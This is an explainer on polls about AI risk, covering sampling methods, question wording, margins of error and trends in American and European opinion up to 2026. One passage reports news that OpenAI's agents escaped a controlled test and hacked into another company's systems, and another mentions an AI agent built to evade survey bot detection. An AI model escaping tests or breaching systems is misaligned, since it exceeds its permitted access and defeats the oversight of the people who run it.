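# Public opinion on AI risk, AI regulation and the pace of AI development

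## How are polls about AI made, and how should their numbers be read?

Public opinion on artificial intelligence (AI) covers what people expect from the technology, which of its dangers they take seriously, and what they want governments and companies to do about it. Researchers have surveyed the public on AI since at least 2014. Polls became much more common in 2022 and 2023, as chatbots such as ChatGPT became widely used, and pollsters began asking the public questions previously left to specialists, such as whether AI might wipe out humanity and whether developers should slow down or stop.

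Polls about AI can seem to contradict each other. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a release from the Quinnipiac University Poll, a polling institute in Connecticut, reported that 73% of American adults in September 2026 were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported that 6% of registered voters had put AI among their top two issues a few months earlier, in a poll for The Argument, an American online magazine. Both figures can be true because the questions measured different things. People could tell Quinnipiac they were concerned about AI without ranking it against other issues. The Argument's respondents had to choose two issues, so that poll measured salience, meaning how much an issue matters to people compared with others. The polls also sampled different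 groups, adults and registered voters, and recruited them in different ways.

### Whom pollsters ask

Once a sample exceeds about a thousand people, how the pollster found them matters more than how many there are. Statistically, the cleanest method is random selection. Quinnipiac calls randomly generated telephone numbers, including unlisted ones, and tries each unanswered number at least three times, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *Methodology*. Other pollsters use a probability panel, a standing group recruited by random selection from the whole population and surveyed repeatedly, mostly online. In the United States, they usually recruit by sending letters to home addresses drawn at random from the Post Office's list. An opt-in panel consists of volunteers recruited through social media ads or websites that pay people to take surveys. The pollster then weights the volunteers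 to resemble the population.

In the summer of 2021, the nonpartisan Pew Research Center gave one questionnaire to three probability panels and three opt-in samples, about 5,000 American adults in each, and checked the answers against 28 benchmarks from government surveys and records. Pew's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* reports an average error of 2.6 percentage points for the probability panels and 5.8 for the opt-in samples. Among adults under 30, the opt-in error was 11.2 points.

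Pew traced much of the error to "bogus respondents", who click through surveys for the reward and mostly answer yes. In the opt-in samples, 8% of adults and 15% of those under 30 said yes to at least ten of sixteen unrelated questions, compared with 1 or 2% on the probability panels. In polls about AI, such respondents inflate support for whichever view "yes" expresses, whether alarmed or relaxed.

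Enns and Marshall (2026) argue in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic* that random selection no longer guarantees quality. Response rates for the most rigorous probability surveys now run from about 1.6 to 3.4%, compared with 36% for telephone surveys in the 1990s, and the few people who take part are unlikely to resemble the rest. They add that Pew tested weak opt-in samples, two of which came from marketplaces that pool respondents from many suppliers. Enns and Marshall both work for Verasight, a survey firm that sells both kinds of sample and supplies The Argument's respondents. According to The Argument's *How our surveys work*, Verasight reaches those respondents through random texting, online targeting and random address sampling. Pew also has an interest in the dispute, because it has its own panel.

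The practical disagreement over opt-in polls is narrower than the rhetoric suggests. In *Do AI and bogus respondents threaten polling's future?*, Courtney Kennedy, who runs Pew Research Center's methods work, accepts that opt-in polls may match probability polls for a single figure covering all adults. They are inaccurate on young adults and on rare beliefs or behaviour. An opt-in poll is therefore decent evidence that a large majority wants safety rules for AI, but poor evidence about what men under 25 think or about any view that only a few percent hold.

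A newer worry is that software now fills in surveys. Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built an AI agent that escaped detection 99.8% of the time, according to 404 Media's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys*. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object in *Reply to Westwood* that completing a survey is far easier than enrolling in a managed panel, building a credible history there and staying unnoticed. One of these researchers works for Prolific, an online survey platform. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reported that Prolific's checker caught all 125 surveys completed by chatbots and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by humans. AI agents can evade detection in tests, but evidence that they have distorted published polls is thin and disputed.

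No sample matches the population exactly, so pollsters weight the responses, counting people from underrepresented groups more heavily. Suppose college graduates make up 60% of a sample but 40% of the population, and that AI worries 50% of graduates and 70% of everyone else. The raw result is 58%. Weighting counts each graduate as two-thirds of a person and each non-graduate as one and a half, which raises the result to 62%. Pollsters choose which traits to weight on. AP-NORC (2026), the polling partnership of the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, uses age, gender, region, race, education and the 2024 presidential vote. Clinton (2024) showed that equally defensible weighting choices could put Kamala Harris anywhere from 0.9 to 9 points ahead in a pre-election poll. Weighting also cannot correct for a trait that nobody has measured. An online sample may match the census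 on age, race and education and still contain too many people who are comfortable with computers, which could skew a poll about AI.

Polls also differ in the population they describe. Quinnipiac's AI polls cover all adults. Polls of registered voters leave out noncitizens and anyone who has not signed up to vote. Some pollsters draw registered voters at random from voter lists, as Fox News' *Poll Methodology Statement* (2026) describes. Likely voters are the people a pollster expects to vote, based on questions about their intentions, past voting and interest in politics. Turnout is hard to predict because roughly a third of eligible Americans skip presidential elections and many feel pressure to say they will vote, according to Pew Research Center's *Key things to know about U.S. election polling in 2024* (2024). Narrowing the population also shrinks the sample. Marquette Law School Poll's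 *Methodology Statement* (2026) lists 1,076 adults for a July 2026 survey, of whom 886 were registered voters and 572 were likely voters.

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), an advocacy group that favours regulating AI, commissioned *AI Toplines* (2026), an online survey of 1,007 likely voters drawn from web panels in June 2026. In a commissioned poll, an organisation with a stake in the result pays for the survey. This does not make the figures wrong, but the sponsor picks the questions, the population (here, likely voters) and which results to publicise.

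### What each kind of question measures

Many pollsters read out a statement and ask whether people agree. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation, cites a typical case in which 65% of people in Great Britain agreed in 2023 with a statement from the polling company Ipsos that AI products and services made them nervous. People may accept a statement like this without holding the view unprompted. Some people also agree with whatever they hear, a tendency known as acquiescence, so the format inflates support for the position in the statement.

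A forced choice makes people pick between stated alternatives. When Quinnipiac asked in September 2026 whether AI would do more harm than good or more good than harm in people's day-to-day lives, 53% chose harm and 34% good. People's tendency to agree with whatever statement they are given has little effect on this format, but the format doesn't record strength of feeling, and the results depend heavily on which alternatives the pollster offers. When Britain's Office for National Statistics asked about AI's risks and benefits, 28% saw more risks and 14% more benefits. Pessimists therefore outnumbered optimists two to one, but the largest group, 43%, said that risks and benefits were equal. Without that option, they would have had to choose a side or give no opinion.

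Concern scales measure how strongly people feel. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that in March 2026, 38% of American adults were very concerned about AI, 42% somewhat, 10% not so concerned and 8% not at all. Headlines usually combine the first two figures into 80%. In the same poll, 35% were very or somewhat excited about AI. Since 80% and 35% add up to 115%, at least 15% of adults must have been both concerned and excited. Each question covers one feeling and involves no trade-off, so "somewhat concerned" is an easy answer to give.

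In a numerical probability question, people give a number, such as the chance from 0 to 100 that AI will cause human extinction. Their answers can distinguish someone who thinks the chance is 2% from someone who thinks it is 20%, though both might call themselves somewhat concerned. However, few people already have such a number in mind, and the reported result can depend on how the pollster summarises the answers. If ninety people say 1% and ten say 60%, the mean is 6.9% while the median, the middle answer, is 1%.

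In any of these formats, a person with no opinion may invent one on the spot. Survey researchers call such an opinion a nonattitude. Ipsos regularly asks about a political candidate who does not exist, and in 2022, 12% of respondents claimed to know at least a fair amount about that candidate. A "don't know" option lets people answer without inventing an opinion, but only 11% of the questions in the database behind GovAI's review included that option.

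### What the margin of error allows

The margin of error is the range within which chance in sampling alone would usually move a result. For a random sample of *n* people, a share *p* of whom give some answer, the margin at the customary 95% level is

1.96 × √( *p* (1 − *p*) / *n* )

The square root in the margin-of-error formula is the typical distance between a sample's result and the population's, and 95% of samples fall within 1.96 times that distance. The margin is widest when opinion splits evenly, so pollsters quote it for *p* = 0.5. For 1,000 people, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.25/1000), or 3.1 percentage points. For 200 people, a common size for a subgroup such as young adults, it is 6.9 points.

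The margin of error on a change between two polls is larger than on either poll alone, because each has its own error. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so for two polls of 1,000 people, each with a margin of 3.1 points, the margin on the change is √(3.1² + 3.1²), or about 4.4 points.

| People in each poll | Margin on one result | Margin on the change between two polls |
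|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| 1,000 | 3.1 | 4.4 |
| 500 | 4.4 | 6.2 |
| 200 | 6.9 | 9.8 |

A rise from 50% to 53% between two polls of 1,000 people is too small to distinguish from no change. If each poll includes only 200 young adults, even a nine-point rise among them is too small.

Actual margins of error are wider than the formula for a simple random sample gives, because weighting makes results less precise. Statisticians call this the design effect. Quinnipiac reported a margin of 3.3 points for its March 2026 poll of 1,397 adults, where the formula gives 2.6. AIPI reported 4.2 points for its 1,007 likely voters, but they were volunteers, so that figure holds only if weighting has made them behave like a random sample.

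Quinnipiac's repeated questions show how to apply this. If its April 2025 poll had about the same margin of error as its March 2026 poll, a change between them needs to reach roughly 4.7 points to stand out from chance. The share expecting more harm than good from AI in daily life rose from 44 to 55%, and the share expecting fewer jobs rose from 56 to 70%, both well above that threshold. The share who thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI rose from 69 to 74%, just above it. The rise in use of AI for school or work, from 24 to 27%, was too small to stand out from chance. So was the fall in the harm figure from 55 to 53% by September 2026, which Quinnipiac rightly described as "little changed".

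Results for small groups need the most caution. Pew Research Center's *2026 National Public Opinion Reference Survey sample sizes and margins of error* (2026) gives a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points for the full sample of 5,511 adults, but 8.0 points for the 229 men under 30 and 7.1 points for the 299 women under 30. A ten-point gap between young men and young women could therefore be due to chance, even in a survey five times the usual size. Long questionnaires also produce more misleading results, because at the 95% level about one result in twenty will miss by more than its margin. A survey with forty questions should produce about two such misses, and those that look surprising are more likely to make headlines.

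The margin of error covers only sampling error. Polls also go wrong because some people cannot be reached or will not answer, and because respondents misread questions. In *Polling Uncertainty, Explained*, polling analyst G. Elliott Morris compared 10,443 American election polls from 1998 to 2025 with the certified results and found that 23% missed by more than the theoretical margin, when 5% should have. In practice, a stated margin of 3 points is closer to 6. Polls about AI cannot be checked against an official count, so it is sensible to double the margin for any single figure. Doubling is too cautious for a change between two polls that one pollster conducted in the same way, because any constant bias cancels out.

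### When a series of polls shows a trend

That advantage disappears when the question changes. Dreksler and colleagues list several British surveys from 2023, four of which asked in different ways whether people viewed AI favourably.

| 2023 | Pollster and question | Favourable | Unfavourable | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | YouGov: optimistic or pessimistic about AI's impact | 19% | 35% | 34% |
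| May | Office for National Statistics: impact on society, from 0 to 10 | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| August | Government tracker: net impact on society | 14% | 25% | 58% |
| October | Government survey: more benefits or more risks | 38% | 48% | not given |

The statistics office's result and the October one cannot show whether British opinion moved, because the questions differ. The first put optimists 14 points ahead, and the second, five months later, put pessimists 10 points ahead. But YouGov had already found pessimists 16 points ahead in May.

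Measuring a trend therefore requires asking the same question, with the same answer options, of the same population, recruited the same way. The question should preferably also come at the same point in the questionnaire, because earlier questions affect later answers. At least three polls are also needed. According to Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error*, almost any two election polls are too few to establish a change in a race, but a series of polls moving in the same direction can establish one even if the change from each poll to the next is within the margin of error.

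Quinnipiac has now asked its harm question three times, with results of 44, 55 and 53%. Between the first two polls, the optimistic share fell by only four points while the share with no opinion fell by seven, so much of the net rise came from a drop in undecided answers. The September poll followed public warnings about rogue AI agents. Shifts after dramatic news may fade, so only later polls can show whether this one lasts.

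Few surveys of AI have met these conditions. The database behind GovAI's review holds 1,872 questions from 218 English-language studies published between 2014 and 2023, and 189 of those studies surveyed the general public. Among the 112 for which the researchers could classify the sampling, 18% used probability samples and 43% recruited people online with no quotas or adjustment. Academics produced 92% of the public surveys, so these figures describe university research better than they describe the work of large polling firms. Different teams asked about "AI", "algorithms", "robots" or "automation", usually with a single question they wrote themselves, and only 17% of publications shared their raw data.

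In January 2025 Dreksler and colleagues knew of no long-running tracker of American attitudes to AI. A German tracker surveyed a thousand people a month from 2020 to 2024, and the British government ran several trackers for shorter periods. Polls covered the rest of the world even less. About three-quarters of the questions were asked only in the Global North, and fewer than a tenth only in the Global South.

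## How has opinion of AI changed since the first surveys?

Americans were wary of AI long before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In 1987, the polling firm Cambridge Reports asked them what effect computers with artificial intelligence would have on society. Of those surveyed, 39% expected more harm than good, 20% expected more good than harm, and 29% expected equal amounts of both. The Monmouth University Poll asked 1,005 adults the same question by telephone in spring 2015. The share expecting more harm had barely changed, at 42%, but the share expecting more good had fallen to 11%.

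### Surveys before ChatGPT

Monmouth also found in 2015 that 44% of people were very or somewhat worried that intelligent machines could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. It is hard to know how much weight to give that figure, because three in ten respondents had never heard the term AI and only 12% had heard a lot about recent developments. Those who had heard nothing about these developments were the most pessimistic, with 51% expecting more harm than good, compared with 33% of those who had heard a lot. Some respondents probably answered without having a real opinion.

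The longest early series of surveys covers European opinion of robots. Eurobarometer, the European Commission's programme of opinion surveys, interviewed almost 27,000 people face to face in each of 2012, 2014 and 2017. Interviewers first described a robot as a machine that helps with everyday tasks without constant guidance, such as a robot cleaner or a co-worker on a factory floor. Robohub's *Study shows public perception of robotics generally positive in EU, but declining* (2015) reported that 70% of Europeans had a positive view of robots in 2012 and 64% in 2014. Gnambs and Appel, in *Are robots becoming unpopular?*, combined three questions into a score from 0 to 9 and found that the average fell from 6.20 in 2012 to 6.01 in 2014 and 5.79 in 2017. They rate a fall of that size as small. Comfort with having a robot assist at work fell more, from 5.09 to 4.17 on a ten-point scale, with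 nearly all of the drop after 2014.

Use of robots does not explain the decline. In 2014, 82% of Europeans who had used a robot viewed robots positively, compared with 60% of those who had not. The share who had used one rose from one in eight in 2012 to one in seven in 2014. If use alone made people favourable, that increase should have raised the overall share with a positive view by about half a point, but the share fell by six points.

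In 2012, 91% of Europeans agreed that robots require careful management, and 89% did in 2014. When the European Commission extended the statement to "robots and artificial intelligence" in 2017, 88% agreed. Eurobarometer's *Artificial Intelligence and the future of work* (2025), a survey of 26,415 people that the Commission's employment department commissioned in spring 2024, found that 84% agreed. Since 2017, the share with a positive view of robots and AI in the workplace had risen one point, to 62%. However, the share who thought the latest digital technologies were good for the economy had fallen 13 points, to 62%, and the share who thought them good for society had fallen eight points, to 56%.

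The most thorough American survey of the period came from GovAI, then part of Oxford University. The online pollster YouGov surveyed 2,000 adults from 6 to 14 June 2018, and Zhang and Dafoe (2019) reported the results in *Artificial Intelligence*. One of the two funders was Good Ventures, a foundation that also funds work on AI safety. Respondents first read a definition of AI and five examples of its uses, drawn at random from fourteen that included translation and disease diagnosis. Afterwards, 41% said they supported developing AI, 22% opposed it, 28% neither supported nor opposed it, and 10% did not know. The examples were mostly benign, which may have raised support.

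To compare Americans with Europeans, Zhang and Dafoe asked Americans whether they agreed with the Eurobarometer statement that the technology requires careful management. They randomly assigned respondents to a version about "AI and robots", "AI" or "robots". The wording made no detectable difference, and overall 82% agreed and 6% disagreed. This makes it safer to treat the European results as a single series, even though their subject changed from robots to robots and AI. GovAI repeated the AI version in early 2023. Preliminary results showed 91% agreement, up from 83% in 2018, according to *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a list that the research group AI Impacts maintained until 2024.

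Support was lower for high-level machine intelligence, which Zhang and Dafoe defined as machines able to do almost all economically relevant tasks better than today's median human at each. In 2018, only 31% of Americans supported developing it and 27% opposed it. The median respondent gave it a 54% chance of arriving by 2028. Yet more respondents expected its consequences for humanity to be on balance bad or extremely bad (34%) than on balance good or extremely good (26%). Twelve percent of all respondents chose "extremely bad", an answer that mentioned possible human extinction.

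Other polls of the time looked much more optimistic. In a 2017 mail survey by Gallup and Northeastern University, 76% of Americans expected AI to change how people live and work within ten years, and 77% of that group thought the change would be positive. The question offered no neutral answer. The Monmouth poll did, and only 11% of its respondents had expected AI to do more good than harm. The trend therefore has to be measured with questions that pollsters repeated.

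### The repeated American questions

Pew's question has the longest run of these surveys. Pew asks whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited. Pew Research Center (2026) lists six waves, all on its probability panel.

| Pew survey | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
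|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Pew worded the question slightly differently in 2021, first explaining that AI programs learn tasks humans typically do. This cannot explain the jump in concern, because the surveys before and after it used identical wording. TechNewsWorld (2023) quoted Alec Tyson, an associate director of research at Pew, calling the 14-point rise in eight months "a notable shift in public opinion". Most of the rise came from the share who were equally concerned and excited, which fell by ten points, while the excited share fell by five. No change since 2023 has been large enough to distinguish from chance. Pew's margin of error for the 3,488 adults it surveyed in 2026 is 1.8 points,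 so a change between two polls of that size must reach about 2.5 points to be statistically significant.

Opinion followed a different trend in Gallup's surveys with Bentley University. *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 40% of adults thought AI did more harm than good in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. Both the fall and the rise are too large to be due to chance, even if each poll had included only a thousand people. Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31% in 2025 to 27% in 2026, but remained above its 2023 level.

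Gallup offers the same three answer choices as Cambridge Reports and Monmouth did, and Monmouth repeated its question in January 2023, so the results can be roughly compared across 39 years.

| Year | Pollster | More harm | Equal amounts | More good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | Cambridge Reports | 39% | 29% | 20% |
| 2015 | Monmouth | 42% | 43% | 11% |
| 2023 | Monmouth | 41% | 46% | 9% |
| 2026 | Gallup | 39% | 52% | 9% |

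The surveys are only loosely comparable, because Monmouth asked what would happen "if computer scientists really were able to develop" AI, while Gallup asks about a technology that most respondents have encountered. Even so, the pessimistic share is about 40% in every row, and the 31% that Gallup recorded in 2025 looks like the exception. The optimistic share has fallen, and the share in the middle has grown. On this measure, the rise in pessimism in 2026 took Americans back to where they had been three years earlier.

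Quinnipiac's series on AI in daily life starts in April 2025, the year of Gallup's low, so the 11-point rise in its harm figure by March 2026 may include some rebound from an unusually mild year. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) also found that the share of Americans expecting AI to do more harm than good in education rose from 54 to 64% between the two surveys. The share who thought the people leading AI development did not represent their interests rose from 37 to 47%, while the share who felt they didn't know enough to answer fell from 54 to 46%. But the share who thought they could trust AI-generated information most or almost all of the time barely changed, going from 22 to 21%.

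A fourth series of surveys shows a similar shift. Research!America, a group that campaigns for health research, commissioned Zogby Analytics to ask which of two statements came closer to people's views. *As AI Becomes Mainstream, Public Opinion Shifts* (Research!America, 2026) reports that the share choosing "significant risks to my quality of life" rose from about 33 to 49%, while the share choosing AI's "tremendous potential" to improve their lives fell from about 52 to 43%. The page dates the first survey to 2020 in one place and August 2023 in another, so it is unclear how quickly opinion changed.

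### Why Pew and Gallup disagree about 2023 to 2025

Between 2023 and 2025, the share of respondents concerned about AI held steady in Pew's surveys (52% to 50%), while the share who were pessimistic fell by nine points in Gallup's. Both organisations offer a middle answer, so having that option cannot by itself explain the difference.

Pew asks people how they feel about AI spreading further into daily life, while Gallup asks them to judge its effect on society. Someone can think AI has so far done about as much good as harm and still be uneasy about having more of it.

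The middle answers also attract different people. In 2026, 52% chose Gallup's "equal amounts of harm and good" but only 37% chose Pew's "equally concerned and excited". A woman who is mildly worried about AI and not at all excited would have to tell Pew she is "more concerned", because "equally" would claim an excitement she doesn't feel. She could tell Gallup "equal amounts", which is also the natural choice for anyone who hasn't seen enough evidence to judge. If she had been alarmed in 2023 and had calmed down by 2025, only Gallup would have recorded the change.

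If Pew's and Gallup's headline figures were exact, the share of adults who were more concerned than excited but didn't think AI did more harm than good was at least 12% in 2023, 19% in 2025 and 13% in 2026. This fits the idea that a group of mildly worried people moved into Gallup's middle answer and then out again, but that remains a guess because neither pollster has published data on the same people answering both questions. It would also explain why Pew's figure barely changed in 2026, since people who were already more concerned than excited would give the same answer even if their view of AI worsened. Both polls found the largest rise in these negative answers over the past year among adults under 30.

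Quinnipiac's question asks about people's own daily lives and offers no middle answer, which magnifies shifts in opinion. As some of the people in Gallup's middle group began to lean towards harm, similar people in Quinnipiac's poll chose harm. The pessimistic share rose by 11 points in about a year in Quinnipiac's poll, by eight in Gallup's and by two in Pew's.

### What the two shifts coincided with

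ChatGPT is the obvious explanation for the jump in concern in 2022–23, but concern does not seem to have risen immediately after its release. Pew's December 2022 wave began twelve days after the release and found concern at 38%, one point above the previous year. The Monmouth University Poll (2023) surveyed 805 adults at the end of January, when 60% had heard of products like ChatGPT. The share who had heard a lot about AI developments had almost tripled since 2015, to 35%, and the share worried about AI's threat to human existence had risen to 55%, but the share expecting more harm than good had not changed. If answers to Pew's question followed the same pattern as answers to Monmouth's question about harm and good, which is uncertain, most of Pew's jump came between February and August 2023.

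Between Pew's two waves, chatbots spread through schools and offices, an open letter in March 2023 called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and in May scientists and company heads signed a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Any of these might have alarmed people, and Pew's data can't separate their effects. There is slight evidence against chatbots as the cause, because opinion of AI that generates text improved a little while concern about AI in daily life was rising. In two YouGov polls listed by AI Impacts, the share calling such AI good for society rose from 13% in January 2023 to 19% in May, and the share calling it bad went from 36% to 34%.

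The rise in 2026 has just as many possible causes. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026), a Bloomberg report on Quinnipiac's March figures, presented them alongside a planned $650 billion of spending on AI infrastructure by four companies, local fights over data centres, tens of millions of dollars from AI investors and executives for the midterm elections, a warning from the head of the AI company Anthropic about "unusually painful" disruption to jobs, and reports that the Pentagon had used Anthropic's technology in operations in Venezuela and Iran. Each is a plausible cause, but Quinnipiac's surveys were eleven months apart, and the rise fits everything that happened between them equally well. There is also no group of Americans who missed the data-centre disputes or the job warnings and whose opinions could serve as a comparison.

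Political campaigns and data centre disputes can be results of the public's dislike of AI as well as causes of it. Candidates campaign on AI partly because voters already dislike it, and people who have come to distrust AI have one more reason to oppose a data centre nearby. The rise in the share of people who think AI's leaders do not represent them could be a cause or a symptom of the general decline in opinion of AI.

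Research!America's explanation is that people see more risk as they learn more, but its chart shows only opinion over time and does not measure what people had learned. Comparisons between better and less informed people are also inconclusive. In Monmouth's 2015 poll, those who had heard the most about AI were the least pessimistic. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll found the reverse on a different question. Of those who felt they knew a great deal about AI, 50% were very concerned, compared with 31% of those who felt they knew hardly anything. If the relationship changes direction, knowledge cannot have a fixed effect on opinion, though what people hear about AI has changed too.

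Years before ChatGPT, Gnambs and Appel proposed a slower mechanism for the European decline. Drawing on an old psychological model of conflicting motives, they suggested that people think mostly about a technology's benefits while it is remote and mostly about its drawbacks as it gets close. The idea fits the drop in comfort with robots at work and the jump in concern that Pew found in 2023. It fits Gallup's series less well, because pessimism there fell for two years while AI was getting steadily closer. News alone explains the changes no better, since the Quinnipiac University Poll found no more people expecting harm in September 2026, after the warnings about rogue AI agents, than in March.

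## How many people fear that AI could end humanity, and how likely do they think it is?

Americans' views on whether AI threatens human survival also barely changed after the warnings of September 2026. In a six-day Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 5 October, 62% of registered voters said AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind, according to CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*. Roughly the same share had said so in August 2025.

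Voters had heard a lot of news about AI risk in between. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reported that OpenAI had revealed over the summer that its agents escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems. In September a researcher at Anthropic resigned over fears that AI could wipe out humanity, and Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic scientist, put the chance of that within a decade at more than 10%. In a separate Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 69% said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown. Perhaps most people who were willing to say yes to a question about what AI "could" do had already done so.

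### The American toplines

| Date | Pollster and population | View measured | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | Monmouth, adults | Worried that AI could threaten human existence | 55% |
| May 2023 | Reuters/Ipsos, Americans | AI could threaten civilisation | 61% |
| August 2025 | Reuters/Ipsos, voters | AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind | about 62% |
| September 2026 | Quinnipiac, adults | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival | 73% |
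| October 2026 | Reuters/Ipsos, registered voters | AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind | 62% |

The May 2023 result, reported in The Star's *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (2023), can't be compared directly with the later Reuters/Ipsos figures, because the collapse of civilisation is not the same as human extinction and the May poll covered Americans in general, not voters. The figures therefore don't show that opinion has been flat for more than three years. Only the August 2025 and October 2026 results are close enough in wording to compare, and two polls are weak evidence of a trend.

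Quinnipiac's higher figure, 73%, combines two levels of concern. In September 2026, 38% of adults told the Quinnipiac University Poll that they were very concerned and 35% that they were somewhat concerned, while 14% were not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all. This result would be consistent with Reuters/Ipsos's 62% if everyone who was very concerned, and about two-thirds of those who were somewhat concerned, also thought AI could get out of control.

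AI could threaten human survival through human misuse as well as by acting on its own. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. Many people evidently fear both, since CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worry AI models will act on their own to harm people. A Politico poll, covered in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), similarly found that about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk.

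These polls establish that most Americans will not rule the danger out, but not how likely they think it is.

### From words to percentages

In April 2023, Rethink Priorities, a think tank that uses surveys partly to advise on outreach about AI risk, tried to measure how likely Americans think it is that AI will end humanity. It recruited 2,444 American adults from the opt-in platform Prolific, adjusted the results to match the population and paid for the survey itself.

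An estimated 9% of adults thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause human extinction within ten years, and 22% thought so for the next fifty. The most common answer for both periods was "not at all likely", chosen by 66% for ten years and 46% for fifty. In YouGov's poll the same month, which set no time limit, 44% called extinction by AI very or somewhat likely. Much of that gap probably comes from the time limit, because a person can think AI will eventually cause human extinction without expecting it by the 2070s.

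Rethink Priorities also worried that people might hide such a belief for fear of seeming irrational, so it asked them to guess how many other Americans held it. The median guess was 13%, while 9% said they held it themselves. Respondents may have slightly understated their own fears, or they may just be poor at guessing what others think.

In June 2023 Rethink Priorities asked a new Prolific sample of 2,407 adults to estimate the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. It estimated that half the population would answer 15% or more. The most common answer was about 1%, and 13% of people said there was no chance. A minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 26%. Americans can therefore seem more or less worried depending on which of these figures is quoted.

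The April and June results are hard to reconcile if "not at all likely" means zero. In April, 46% called extinction within fifty years "not at all likely". If opinion had not changed by June, they would correspond to roughly the lowest 46% of the June answers, which range from zero to nearly 15%. The extra quarter-century in the June question explains some of the difference, and the rest of the June questionnaire, which presented the May 2023 statement on extinction from AI, may explain some too. Everyday worry about AI hardly changed, though, with 72% saying in April that they worried a little or not at all and 68% saying so in June. The most likely explanation is the switch from words to percentages, and Rethink Priorities itself warned that such answers could be very sensitive to how the question is posed.

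### The same people, asked in odds

A survey attached to the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament showed the extent of this sensitivity. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, organised the tournament. From June to October, experts on threats to humanity and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, estimated and debated the risks. Williams, who wrote up part of the results with the institute, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. For comparison, the institute also surveyed 912 members of the public, all college graduates and mostly from the UK and the US.

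When asked for percentages, the graduates gave a median chance of 5% that humanity would go extinct by 2100 from any cause, and a 2% chance that AI would be the cause.

The institute then asked people from the same sample the question in a different form. It showed them ten examples of odds, including a 1-in-2 chance that a coin lands tails, a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and a 1-in-10,000,000 chance that a random newborn becomes president of the United States. Respondents then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance" for each risk. The median was 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause by 2100 and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

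The estimate for any cause had fallen from 5% to 1 in 15 million, a factor of 750,000. Taken literally, the typical graduate now thought a given baby was three times as likely to become president as AI was to end humanity this century.

It is unclear which answer is closer to what the graduates believed. A percentage scale may push people's estimates up, because 1% can feel like the smallest reasonable answer. A list of examples that includes lightning deaths and future presidents may push them down. The institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so its survey cannot separate the two effects. Readers commenting under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* suggested testing this by giving some people the rare events written as percentages and others a list of more common events written as odds. An employee of the institute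 replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team.

Rounding up to 1% can't fully explain the difference. The median of the graduates' first answers was 5%, so fewer than half can have answered 1% or less, yet half of the later answers were 1 in 15 million or lower. If the same mix of people answered both times, some must have gone from 2% or more to less than one in ten million. The graduates were also able to write small percentages, since their median answer for extinction caused by AI by 2030 was 0.001%.

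The estimated risk from AI, relative to the risk from all causes, was similar in both formats. The median for AI was 40% of the median for all causes when people answered in percentages, and 50% when they answered in odds. This is only a rough check, because the ratio of two medians may not match the typical person's ratio, but it suggests that people had some sense of how AI compares with other dangers and almost none of the absolute size of the risk. Neither 5% nor 1 in 15 million is adequate on its own as the public's estimate.

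### How one belief produces several answers

Asking people to pick the single most likely cause of human extinction exaggerates small differences between risks. If everyone thought nuclear war 3% likely and AI 2% likely, nobody would pick AI. When Rethink Priorities asked people to choose in April 2023, 42% chose nuclear war and only 4% chose AI, fewer than chose climate change, an asteroid or a pandemic. The tournament's graduates, who answered in percentages, had given nuclear war and AI the same median estimate, 2%.

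The same person can seem terrified or untroubled by AI depending on which question a pollster asks. Someone who believes there is a 1% chance that AI will kill everyone this century could say that AI could threaten humanity, that it is unlikely to wipe humanity out, and that the most likely cause of extinction is nuclear war, which she puts at 2%. She could also say she is very concerned, since a 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths.

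"Concerned" is the vaguest of these words. Rethink Priorities pointed out that people might hear it as a question about how probable extinction is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel. Hardly anyone would call the end of humanity a minor matter, so nearly everyone who hears it as a question about severity would say they are concerned. As for anxiety, under 10% told Rethink Priorities in April 2023 that they worried about AI a lot in their daily lives. Worry was also more closely associated with expecting AI to do more harm than good than with expecting extinction. Rethink Priorities guessed that this was because losing a job is easier to picture than human extinction.

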